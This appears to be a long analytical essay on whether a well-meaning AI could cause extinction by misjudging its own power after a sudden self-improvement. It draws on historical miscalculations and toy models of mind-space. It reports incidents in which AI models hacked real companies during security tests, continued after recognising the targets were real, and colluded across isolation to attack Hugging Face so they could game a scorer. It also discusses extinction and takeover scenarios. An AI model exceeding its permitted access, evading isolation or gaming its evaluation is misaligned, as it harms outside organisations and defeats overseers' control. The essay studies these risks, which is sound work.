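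A system can also give extinction too much weight because it would prevent all future generations. Richards and colleagues raise this problem about human priorities when they compare fear of extinction caused by AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. A system that reasoned this way could neither release a new medicine nor withhold it, because both choices carry some chance of extinction.

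A limit on total risk avoids both problems. If the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction per century and the system takes a thousand risky actions a day, each action can carry a risk of about three in a trillion. But nobody should trust an estimate that precise. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the system's reasoning is flawed, and that an action based on flawed reasoning ends in disaster one time in a thousand. The real risk is then at least one in a million, however small a number the system calculates.

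A risk limit works for a system whose estimates are good, but it would not stop the marine system, which never estimated the chance of an ecological disaster. That system needs a rule that applies whatever it believes about the danger. For example, the rule could require it to test any self-replicating thing first in a sealed tank and then in a slightly larger one, so that a failure at any stage stays local. Limits on side effects would also help. Testing in small steps takes time, and it doesn't work for a physical reaction that has no small version.

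Vermeer rejects the precautionary case for shutting down AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. This objection is much weaker against a rule that only delays irreversible actions.

### Does extinction take sustained effort?

Vermeer's work also provides the strongest argument against accidental extinction. He writes in Scientific American that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change if it tried.

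They judged that even the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, as would ordinary global warming. They thought engineered diseases could plausibly cause extinction, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, but only if someone produced a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped.

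Vermeer concludes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident." The AI would have to intend to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, hide what it was doing, and persuade people to help. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. An AI that caused the collapse by accident would not be aiming for extinction, so it would have no reason to take that further action.

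This argument is strong for the cases the team studied, but it applies less to collapse. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND thought AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access and authority. The argument also has little bearing on threats outside the three categories. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a more advanced AI need not limit itself to methods that RAND could think of. However, the reply's main scenario doesn't support the case for an accident, because it still involves sustained effort, with a very long time to complete it. In that scenario, an AI first takes control of humanity, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction, and can then cause extinction whenever it likes.

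Richards and colleagues doubt extinction for a different reason. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep them alive. It would need them until the economy was fully automated, and people would have many opportunities to intervene before then. This is a sensible reply to fears of a hostile AI, but the marine system's goals already include people's survival, and that doesn't protect them from a danger the system fails to recognize.

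The best reply to both sceptics is that some processes continue without further action. A microbe needs no plan or electricity to spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that, in vulnerable enough infrastructure, one action could also start failures that continue without the AI. Richards and colleagues give a biological example. In the Late Devonian period, the rapid diversification of plants changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. They use this to show that a species doesn't have to be intelligent to cause extinctions, and it also shows that causing them doesn't take deliberate effort. However, the plants had a very long time, whereas people could respond to a new microbe within weeks.

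A self-sustaining process would not necessarily cause human extinction, because nothing directs it toward survivors. To kill everyone, it would have to reach people through something nobody can avoid, such as the air or the climate, and stay deadly as survivors became scarce. An infectious disease tends to spread less as people become scarce, because it needs new people to infect. A runaway physical reaction would meet both conditions, if one were possible.

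The marine microbe probably would not kill everyone. Plankton carry out roughly half of the world's photosynthesis, but the atmosphere already holds enough oxygen for thousands of years, and people could go on farming the land. Losing the plankton would kill most sea life and disrupt the climate, and the resulting famines and wars might bring down civilisation. To kill everyone, the microbe would also have to make farming fail almost everywhere until the last stored food and sheltered gardens were gone.

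## When have people or machines misjudged their own power?

The marine institute's accident could happen only if an expert designer badly misjudged how far the effects of its own action would reach. People have made this kind of mistake with a bomb, a computer program and a trading system. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies after mistaking their environment for a simulation. None of these people or machines had just become more capable, so the cases can't show what a sudden jump in ability would do. They only help answer whether a highly skilled person or machine can still misjudge the scale of an effect.

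### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, physicists on the Manhattan Project began to worry that an explosion might set fire to the air. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

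The fire would have been nuclear. In hot enough air, nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to react and release energy. If this energy heats the surrounding air faster than the heat escapes, the reaction spreads. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946. They compared the energy the reactions would produce with the energy hot electrons would radiate away through the transparent air.

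Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that every reaction would release as much energy as the most dangerous one they considered. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only about twice the gains.

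No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The physicists calculated that this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% of the energy to reach it. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread through the air. It still called for more research, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

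The physicists judged their own power correctly. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the first test, had expected a quick flash. When the light seemed to last for seconds, he first thought that the atmosphere had caught fire. If he had been right, nobody could have stopped it, so the only protection was a calculation made beforehand. In that calculation, the physicists replaced each missing measurement with a pessimistic guess. The marine system instead relies on its record of 998 dead microbes where it lacks measurements.

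### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The designers had underestimated how much of their fuel would react. About 40% of its lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would take part in the reaction. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute very little. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 apart and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

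The explosion was over before anyone could respond, and it ended because the bomb had used up what it could burn. The fallout lasted longer. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that it reached several inhabited islands within hours. It forced the evacuation of three atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Monitors landed on one of these atolls, Utirik, on 3 March, two days after the test, and its people were waiting to leave that day. Documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* record that officials delayed the return of people from another, Rongelap, because conditions there remained unsafe.

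Besides the yield, the planners had to forecast where the winds would carry the fallout. One pre-test estimate scaled up measurements from a Nevada explosion that was thousands of times smaller. The marine system similarly uses its predecessor's results to predict what its own microbe will do.

An error by a factor of two and a half is not always disastrous. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so that distance would have been only about 36% greater than planned. With a correct estimate, the government would probably have held the test anyway, but it might have cleared a larger area first.

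Castle Bravo is still strong evidence that experts can underestimate their own power, because its designers were among the best in the world and had tested hydrogen bombs before. They left out a reaction that mattered, whereas the ignition study had considered many possible reactions and assumed the worst about each. An error as large as theirs could have wiped out the ignition study's smallest safety margin, although the study's pessimistic assumptions gave it further protection.

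### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show that network security was poor. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he intended the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that it wouldn't disturb anyone's work.

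Morris knew that many copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it. He therefore programmed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy, and to move on if it did. But a programmer could have kept the worm out by making a clean computer report that it had a copy. To get around this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He expected any surplus copies to disappear when people shut down their machines, which they typically did every week or two.

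This plan depended on how many questions each copy would ask before a shutdown stopped it. Once nearly every machine is infected, seven questions produce about one extra copy. If machines shut down every ten days and each copy asks fewer than seven questions in that time, the copies don't pile up. If each copy asks one question an hour, it asks 240 in ten days and produces about 34 more copies, each of which does the same. These rates are invented, but they show why the guess mattered. As in a cascade of failures, there is a threshold, and Morris crossed it because he misjudged a single rate.

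Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* reports that the worm spread within hours of its release on the evening of 2 November. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* reports that staff at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed their computers slowing down that night, and that the worm reached about 10% of the internet. Morris soon saw that it was copying itself much faster than he had expected. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Staff at each site had to deal with the worm themselves, at an estimated cost of $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

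Morris's aim was not entirely harmless, since he broke into other people's computers and tried to hide the worm. The court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he had meant to break in, not that he had meant to do damage. The damage itself closely matches the accidental scenario. Morris was skilled, had foreseen this danger, and had built in a safeguard, which failed because one number was wrong. He discovered his mistake quickly, but by then the worm had blocked the channel he needed to correct it.

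### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order system received 212 small customer orders and made four million trades in 45 minutes, buying or selling more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

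The cause was an old piece of code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It split large orders into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether the old code still worked. Seven years later, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The setting that switched on the new software on the other servers switched on the old code on that one. The old code then kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

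Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the part sending orders never received this information and kept sending more. In this limited sense, the system had an outdated model of itself. A more capable AI could have the same fault if the part that chose its actions didn't receive the latest results.

Knight also had plenty of warning. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the position exceeded it. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

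Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the old code then ran on those servers too. The damage continued until Knight stopped sending orders.

This comparison needs the most caution, because the software had no beliefs about its power in any ordinary sense. It was closer to a weak program in a critical job than to a superintelligence. But the people responsible were experienced, and an hour and a half of warnings didn't help them. Evidence of a danger helps only if it reaches a person or program that can stop the action.

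### Models that thought their targets were simulated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each model had been doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access. But the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it.

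The models therefore began with a false belief, but they responded differently as evidence against it appeared.

| Model | Its belief early on | Its later conclusion | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs, one organisation) | The company it had found was the intended target | The company's systems were real, though in two runs it decided they must be part of the exercise | Continued |
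| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | If this was the real internet, its plan would be a real attack | It was still in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model (one run) | The machines it reached were simulated | Its target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 is the most revealing case because it had considered that its environment might be real, then rejected the idea. One of its reasons was that the date on the computers was in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic doesn't explain this inference. A likely explanation is that the model had learned mostly from older text, so it mistook the correct date for an invented future one.

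The model then released a harmful program on a public website, and the program ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that the model hadn't known existed. When automated scanners began installing the program, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Because it had already decided that nothing was real, it could explain away any further evidence the same way.

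A strong enough initial belief can make it look reasonable to dismiss evidence against it. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something 50 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. It should now give about a 5% chance that its target is real. A simulation is still much more likely, but most people would not attack a company if there were a 5% chance that it was real. The model must therefore consider how much harm it would do if it were wrong, as well as which explanation is more likely. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reaches a similar judgement about Mythos 5. It says the model's behaviour fell short regardless of what the model believed about its environment.

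The models mostly misjudged their situation, and there is no sign that they underestimated their skills. They used basic methods, and the harm was possible because their actions could reach further than they had been told. The marine system misjudges both its skills and its situation, since it doesn't know how hardy its new microbe is or that the drain will let the microbe escape.

Opus 4.7 only partly fits the accidental scenario. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real but carried on, so ignorance does not fully explain what it did after that. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

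The affected organisations gave no early warning. The first incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that prompted Anthropic's review also began in a security test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype never intended for release.

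METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found from these agents' recorded reasoning that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to trick the automatic scorer into giving them a pass. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), which has the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

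The agents' aim was small, but they were willing to do harm to achieve it, so the attack was closer to knowing indifference than to an accident. Better information about whether Hugging Face was real would not have stopped them the way it stopped Anthropic's internal model.

The agents attacked another company partly because of a false belief. Within about four hours, they had worked out a general way to produce the answers their tasks required. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could already have passed. They underestimated what they had achieved and did far more than their aim required, whereas the marine system underestimates its power and takes too little care.

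METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI's test relied on the agents being isolated, so the people running it underestimated their combined power. The agents gained this power without any of them becoming more intelligent. The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the runs ended on the 12th.

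METR's findings are limited because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator calls the attack a major warning shot. That description is fair for the danger of agents cooperating to cheat, but the attack provides less evidence about systems that do harm without knowing it.

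### How large the errors were, and why the damage stopped

The largest errors came from processes that repeat themselves. Castle Bravo was a single explosion, and its yield was about two and a half times the forecast. Knight's software repeated one mistake until the firm's position was thousands of times over its limit, and Morris's worm made copies that made more copies. The tenfold margin in the marine institute's release rule would have covered an error the size of Castle Bravo's. But a microbe copies itself, as the worm did, so a small error about its survival could produce a very large error about its effects.

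Something other than the judgement of the people or machines responsible usually limited the damage. The bomb had a limited amount of fuel. The worm could run on only two kinds of computer, and switching off an infected computer removed it. The website's security system took down Mythos 5's program after about an hour. Anthropic's internal model is the clearest exception, because it recognised its mistake and stopped, though only after it had broken in. Natural limits might also restrict a microbe in the open sea, but nobody could remove it by switching something off, as they could with the worm.

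These cases also make large errors look more common than they are, because people remember the tests and programs that went wrong. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and Castle Bravo was the only American test anywhere to cause immediate harm to civilians, according to Kunkle and Ristvet. Anthropic found problems in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a problem in any single run is unlikely, but a company that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs should still expect several.

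There is also an opposite bias, because nobody would be left to record an accident that killed everyone. The limited effects of all these errors are therefore weak evidence that the next one's effects will be limited. If many of them had nearly destroyed the world, that would be a reason to expect worse, but none came close.

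## How small a part of mind-space do such systems occupy?

Castle Bravo and the Morris worm show that skilled people can misjudge the scale of what they do, but not how many possible AI systems would have a harmless aim, improve suddenly, and then misjudge their own power badly enough to destroy the world. A natural reason to doubt the scenario is that hardly any mind would combine all four traits, though it is surprisingly difficult to say what "hardly any" means here.

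### The map of possible minds

The usual picture of mind-space comes from Yudkowsky's essay "The Design Space of Minds-in-General" (2008). It describes a map on which all human minds fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. A larger region around the dot contains smarter minds that we would still recognise as people, and a still larger region around that contains whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map contains every other possible mind, and Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

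The essay is mainly a warning against generalising about minds. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion ways to specify a mind in a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true. Almost any consistent combination of traits is therefore possible, including the four traits of the marine institute's system if they are consistent with one another.

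*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes mind-space more exactly by treating each mind as a program. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which also represents a whole number, so every mind has its own number. In principle, a computer could list all minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode a mind. No general method can identify these numbers, so Yampolskiy suggests giving each test an arbitrary time limit.

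He also proves that there are infinitely many minds, if a difference of one fact makes two minds distinct. We can copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeat this to get as many new minds as we like. The same method turns one marine system into infinitely many equally dangerous ones and one harmless chess program into infinitely many harmless ones, so finding the dangerous share would mean dividing one infinity by another.

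The answer then depends on the order in which we count. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half the numbers are even. If we list two odd numbers for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the list is even. So the claim that accidental destroyers occupy a tiny part of mind-space has no definite meaning without a measure, which is a rule for how much each mind counts.

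### Three ways to measure a share

The simplest measure sets a maximum length and counts every program up to that length once. Just over half of all strings up to any limit have exactly the maximum length, so the result mostly describes the longest programs allowed and depends heavily on an arbitrary limit.

Another measure gives simpler minds more weight, for example by halving a mind's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. The length of that description is the mind's Kolmogorov complexity, which Yampolskiy proposes as a measure of how complex a mind's design is. He notes that no general method can compute it. It also depends on the programming language used for the description. If changing the language shortens one mind's description by 100 bits and leaves another's the same, their relative weights change by a factor of about 10^30.

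The third measure weights each mind by the chance that developers would build it. This is the one that matters for risk, because only minds that get built can destroy anything. It is also the only one that requires knowing about companies, customers and training methods as well as programs.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose mind-space contained only 100 programs. One keeps its old forecasts when it improves, and its shortest description takes 1,000 bits. The other 99 have an extra routine that revises their forecasts, so each takes 1,010 bits. Developers can see that the routine is useful and include it in four out of five systems.

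| Measure | Share of minds that keep old forecasts |
|---|---|
| Counting each program once | 1% |
| Weighting by simplicity | 91% |
| Weighting by what developers build | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but the figure for simplicity is high for a real reason, which is that a mind can be simpler if it lacks the machinery to keep its self-model up to date. Each of the 99 longer programs counts 1/1,024 as much as the short one, so together they have less than a tenth of its weight. A real mind might have no separate forecasts to revise, and then this advantage would disappear.

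### Between two thresholds

The argument that accidental destroyers are rare compares two levels of ability. The destruction threshold is the level from which a system's actions could destroy the world, and the foresight threshold is the level from which it would reliably foresee that an action could do so. An accidental destroyer has to be above the first and below the second. This is impossible if the foresight threshold is lower, and even if it is higher, the gap between them may be a small part of the range from simple programs to the best possible minds.

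One reason to think the window is empty is that people can already describe disasters they can't cause. A marine biologist could warn that a very hardy microbe might crowd out the plankton long before anyone could design such a microbe. Benthall argues more generally that a superintelligence could destroy humanity only if self-modification rapidly improved its ability to predict its environment. If he is right, a system that gained the power to destroy humanity would also have gained foresight.

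But describing a danger in general is easier than recognising it in a particular design. The designers of Castle Bravo understood fusion very well and still overlooked a reaction in their own fuel. Prediction also involves more than one skill. An AI that can predict how a protein will fold may be able to design a microbe, but predicting what the microbe will do to the ocean takes measurements that perhaps nobody has made. The order of the two thresholds, neither of which has been measured, could therefore differ between biology, physics and software.

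### Could an unstoppable mind be so mistaken?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that the window is logically empty. He discusses stories in which an AI that is supposed to make people happy forces them all onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. He finds it inconsistent to describe the AI as so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet able to believe that kindness could mean doing something violent to people against their will. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had similarly objected in 2006 that the AI in Yudkowsky's example, which fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, could control a galaxy but couldn't tell a drawing of a smile from a person.

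Loosemore's best argument is that a capable system would know its own reasoning can go wrong. It would know that its probabilities contain errors, that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short, and that an update to its reasoning machinery can change its conclusions in unexpected ways. The stories assume that the AI never considers such errors once it reaches a conclusion. Loosemore expects the system to notice the conflict between this stubbornness and what it knows about itself, and to redesign itself. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, adds that real developers put sanity checks into their systems all the time. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) reports that it took long discussions to understand Loosemore's point, which then seemed important.

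Unlike the nanny, which misreads its goal, the marine system misjudges its power. The argument still applies, because the marine system has just changed how it reasons and should know that its old conclusions may no longer hold.

Critics on LessWrong replied to Loosemore that a superintelligence might fully understand what its makers wanted and still have no motive to provide it. Its goals come from code that the makers wrote when they understood much less, and learning what they meant gives it no reason to replace those goals. The makers also can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write the code for its first version.

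This reply is a good defence of the scenario in which an AI foresees the harm and is indifferent to it. It doesn't help the accidental scenario, where the system cares about the ocean but doesn't know what its microbe will do. The reply grants Loosemore's point that a powerful enough AI would know, and the accidental scenario requires that to be false.

The accidental scenario therefore needs its own answer to Loosemore. Part of the answer is that a system can know it makes mistakes without knowing where they are. The marine system can't recheck every forecast or simulate every action, and nothing in its record marks the pond test as risky.

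A sanity check also catches only the errors it tests for. Loosemore discusses a check in which the AI compares its plan with what its programmers say they intended, and asks them about any mismatch. At the marine institute, this check would find no mismatch, because the staff, like the AI, want cleaner seawater and expect the microbe to die overnight.

Elsewhere, Loosemore argues that a machine so confused about the world would never have become powerful. This is convincing if the machine gained its power through years of acting in the world, where its errors would have held it back or led someone to correct them. It is less convincing if the machine gained its power in four minutes by editing code, because only errors about code could have held it back. Loosemore's critics make a similar point about ethics when they argue that a self-improving AI has to be good at programming but need not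 be good at anything else its successors will do.

Loosemore also appeals to the minds that already exist. He contrasts AI built around explicit logical statements with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they roughly agree. He counts the about seven billion human minds of 2014 as the swarm kind, while no logic-based system had general human-level ability at that time. He expects swarm minds to consider context and to be less brittle.

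This was a fair count, but the seven billion belong to the same species as the designers of Castle Bravo, who underestimated their bomb's yield. Today's language models are neural networks, so they are also closer to his swarm than to his logic machine. Yet Claude Mythos 5 kept believing that its targets were simulated, so even a flexible mind can evidently hold on to a wrong conclusion, at least for a while.

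Loosemore's argument shows that a lasting error is unlikely, because the longer a system acts on an old model of itself, the more chances it has to notice that something is wrong. But the accident can happen even if the error lasts only until the system releases one microbe.

### Two models of a climb

Yampolskiy observes that a mind that improves itself arguably becomes a different mind. A take-off is therefore a path through mind-space, and which regions it crosses matters more than how large they are. Most self-improving systems could pass through a region that is tiny under every measure.

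Two toy models show when a system on such a path would risk causing an accident. In both, ability is a single number, and each version is g times as strong as the last.

In the first, foresight depends only on a system's level of ability, and the foresight threshold is 1.5 times the destruction threshold. The number of versions that fall between the two is

ln 1.5 / ln g

If each version is 2% stronger than the last (g = 1.02), about 20 successive versions can destroy the world but can't reliably foresee doing so. If g is above 1.5, a take-off can skip this window. The formula then gives the chance that a version lands in it, as long as the starting point is unrelated to the position of the thresholds. For g = 100, the chance is about 9%.

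Large steps are no safer than small ones by this measure, because the average time in the window is the same. Suppose a system becomes a million times as strong in four minutes. With 2% steps, it goes through about 700 versions, each lasting a third of a second, and spends about seven seconds in the window. With hundredfold steps, it needs only three cycles of 80 seconds each and has a 9% chance of spending one of them in the window, which also averages about seven seconds.

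A system that passes through the window in seven seconds has little time to do anything irreversible. The danger is greater if it stops improving while in the window, and a smaller jump is more likely to end there. If the window lies somewhere within the jump, and the system is equally likely to stop at any point on a logarithmic scale, its chance of stopping in the window is about 3% for a millionfold jump and about 18% for a tenfold one. On this model, removing a forgotten limit could be more likely to cause an accident than a full intelligence explosion, provided the smaller jump reaches the window. Yampolskiy also expects a self-improving mind to have many improvements available at first and fewer after every generation. If that makes the later steps smaller, a window high on the scale would contain more versions of the system.

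The second model drops the foresight threshold and assumes instead that the self-model always describes the previous version. If A(n) is the ability of version n, that version believes its ability is A(n − 1). Let D be the destruction threshold. For the first version that reaches it,

A(n − 1) < D ≤ A(n)

For any value of g, this version wrongly believes that it is below the threshold, and it underestimates its ability by a factor of g. It could be excellent at predicting consequences and still go wrong, because it bases its predictions on too low an estimate of its own ability.

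An error of 2% will rarely matter. A careful system could also leave a margin, for example by treating itself as dangerous once it believes it is within a factor of ten of D. With that margin, the first dangerous version can go unnoticed only if g is above 10. The chance of this is then 1 − ln 10 / ln g, again assuming the starting point is unrelated to the threshold.

| Growth per version (g) | First model: versions in the window | Second model: size of the error | Second model: chance of getting past a tenfold margin |
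|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | About 20 | 2% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 times | 0 |
| 10 | 18% chance of one | 10 times | 0 |
| 100 | 9% chance of one | 100 times | 50% |
| 10,000 | 4% chance of one | 10,000 times | 75% |

The rarity argument relies on the first model, in which foresight comes automatically with ability, so a larger jump is more likely to carry a system safely past the window. In the second model, the system's self-model has to catch up after each jump, so larger jumps are more likely to lead to the kind of serious error that causes the accident.

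The second model also understates the marine system's error, because it assumes the self-model is only one version behind, so that only one version in the whole take-off misjudges which side of the threshold it is on. The marine system's file describes the system as it was before the take-off began. If a file is 200 versions old, steps of only 2% compound to an error of about fiftyfold, and 200 versions in a row wrongly judge themselves harmless.

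Real systems probably fall between the two models. In tests of self-knowledge so far, models' descriptions of themselves have reflected some changes but not others, and none of the tests involved a large jump in ability.

### Multiplying the four parts

The scenario's four parts aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities is not a sound way to argue that it is rare. If each part had a 10% chance (an invented figure), multiplying would give one in 10,000 for the whole scenario. But a sudden jump puts the system's self-model out of date, and a system that doesn't know its own strength is less likely to hold back from a destructive action.

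Suppose the jump still has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the self-model has a 50% chance of falling behind. If both happen, the aim has a 50% chance of being harmless, and if all three hold, the system has a 10% chance of destroying the world. The product is now one in 400, 25 times as high as before.

Dependence can also make the scenario less likely, because a system that can rewrite itself skilfully in four minutes probably understands itself well. If its self-model falls behind after only 1% of jumps and the other numbers stay the same, the product drops to one in 20,000. Changing the assumption about this one link therefore changes the answer by a factor of 50.

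Yudkowsky has named a related mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists many things that all have to happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. He thinks people who do this often fail to ask how likely each stage is once the earlier ones have happened, are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and overlook other ways of reaching the same result. His example is an August 2015 estimate by the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump roughly a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him about a 50% chance at each.

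The result also depends on how many stages we divide the event into. Four stages with an 80% chance each give a combined probability of 41%. If we split each stage into five smaller ones and still give each an 80% chance, the combined probability falls to about 1%, even though the event is the same.

The fallacy is a good reason to distrust a very small product, but it doesn't show that the true number is large. However the parts depend on each other, the whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely part. If a take-off within minutes has a 1% chance of ever happening, the accidental scenario has at most a 1% chance, even if such a jump always left the AI's model of itself out of date. The warning about overlooked routes also matters less here than usual. An AI might well destroy the world in some other way, but that wouldn't make this scenario more likely.

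### Minds that people build

Arguments about shares of mind-space often treat the first superintelligence as if someone had picked it at random. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reconstructs one such argument. Ben Goertzel was working on a general AI and advised the Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found. People around the institute kept telling him that his project would probably kill everyone. The argument's premises are that a random mind would very probably not be friendly to humans, that human values are fragile, that a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and that a takeoff would probably end badly unless someone had proved the design safe beforehand.

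Goertzel calls the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible" but disagrees much more with the rest. He thinks a hard takeoff is possible but can't estimate its odds. He expects AI to progress gradually to the point where a hard takeoff could start, and he expects a system to have obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human before then. He says that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's map, since almost anything is possible somewhere on it.

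Goertzel's recommended approach also gives a reason to question the assumption of a random draw. He wants developers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behave, and use the results to decide what to build next. Later minds would then descend from minds that people had already examined. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of AI that maximises a reward as dangers of AI in general. If he is right, the dangers they describe apply to only part of mind-space.

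In a discussion of an AI that tortures simulated people, a LessWrong commenter objected to treating AIs as random draws from mind-space. The commenter wrote that the odds of such an AI have almost nothing to do with its share of mind-space, because someone would have to choose it deliberately or get it by narrowly missing a friendly design.

This matters even more for the accidental scenario, because the marine system's developers came close to building what they intended. They succeeded in giving it a harmless aim. They also wanted it to know its own abilities, but they did not make it revise its forecasts after it changed itself. A harmless aim might be one of the rarest of the four traits in a random draw, but it should be one of the most common among systems that people build.

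Developers also make the scenario less likely by looking for faults, since tests can reveal that a system is overconfident about ordinary tasks. But nobody can test the version that the take-off produces before it exists, and a forecast that was accurate for the earlier version would have passed every test.

The writer John David Pressman argues in his essay "Varieties of Doom" that trained models converge, so separate projects end up with systems that have much in common. This is another reason to doubt that the minds people build are scattered across mind-space. He doesn't think convergence settles what goals the systems will have. In one of his examples, a machine species that starts from a model trained on human culture resembles people in temperament but still kills them.

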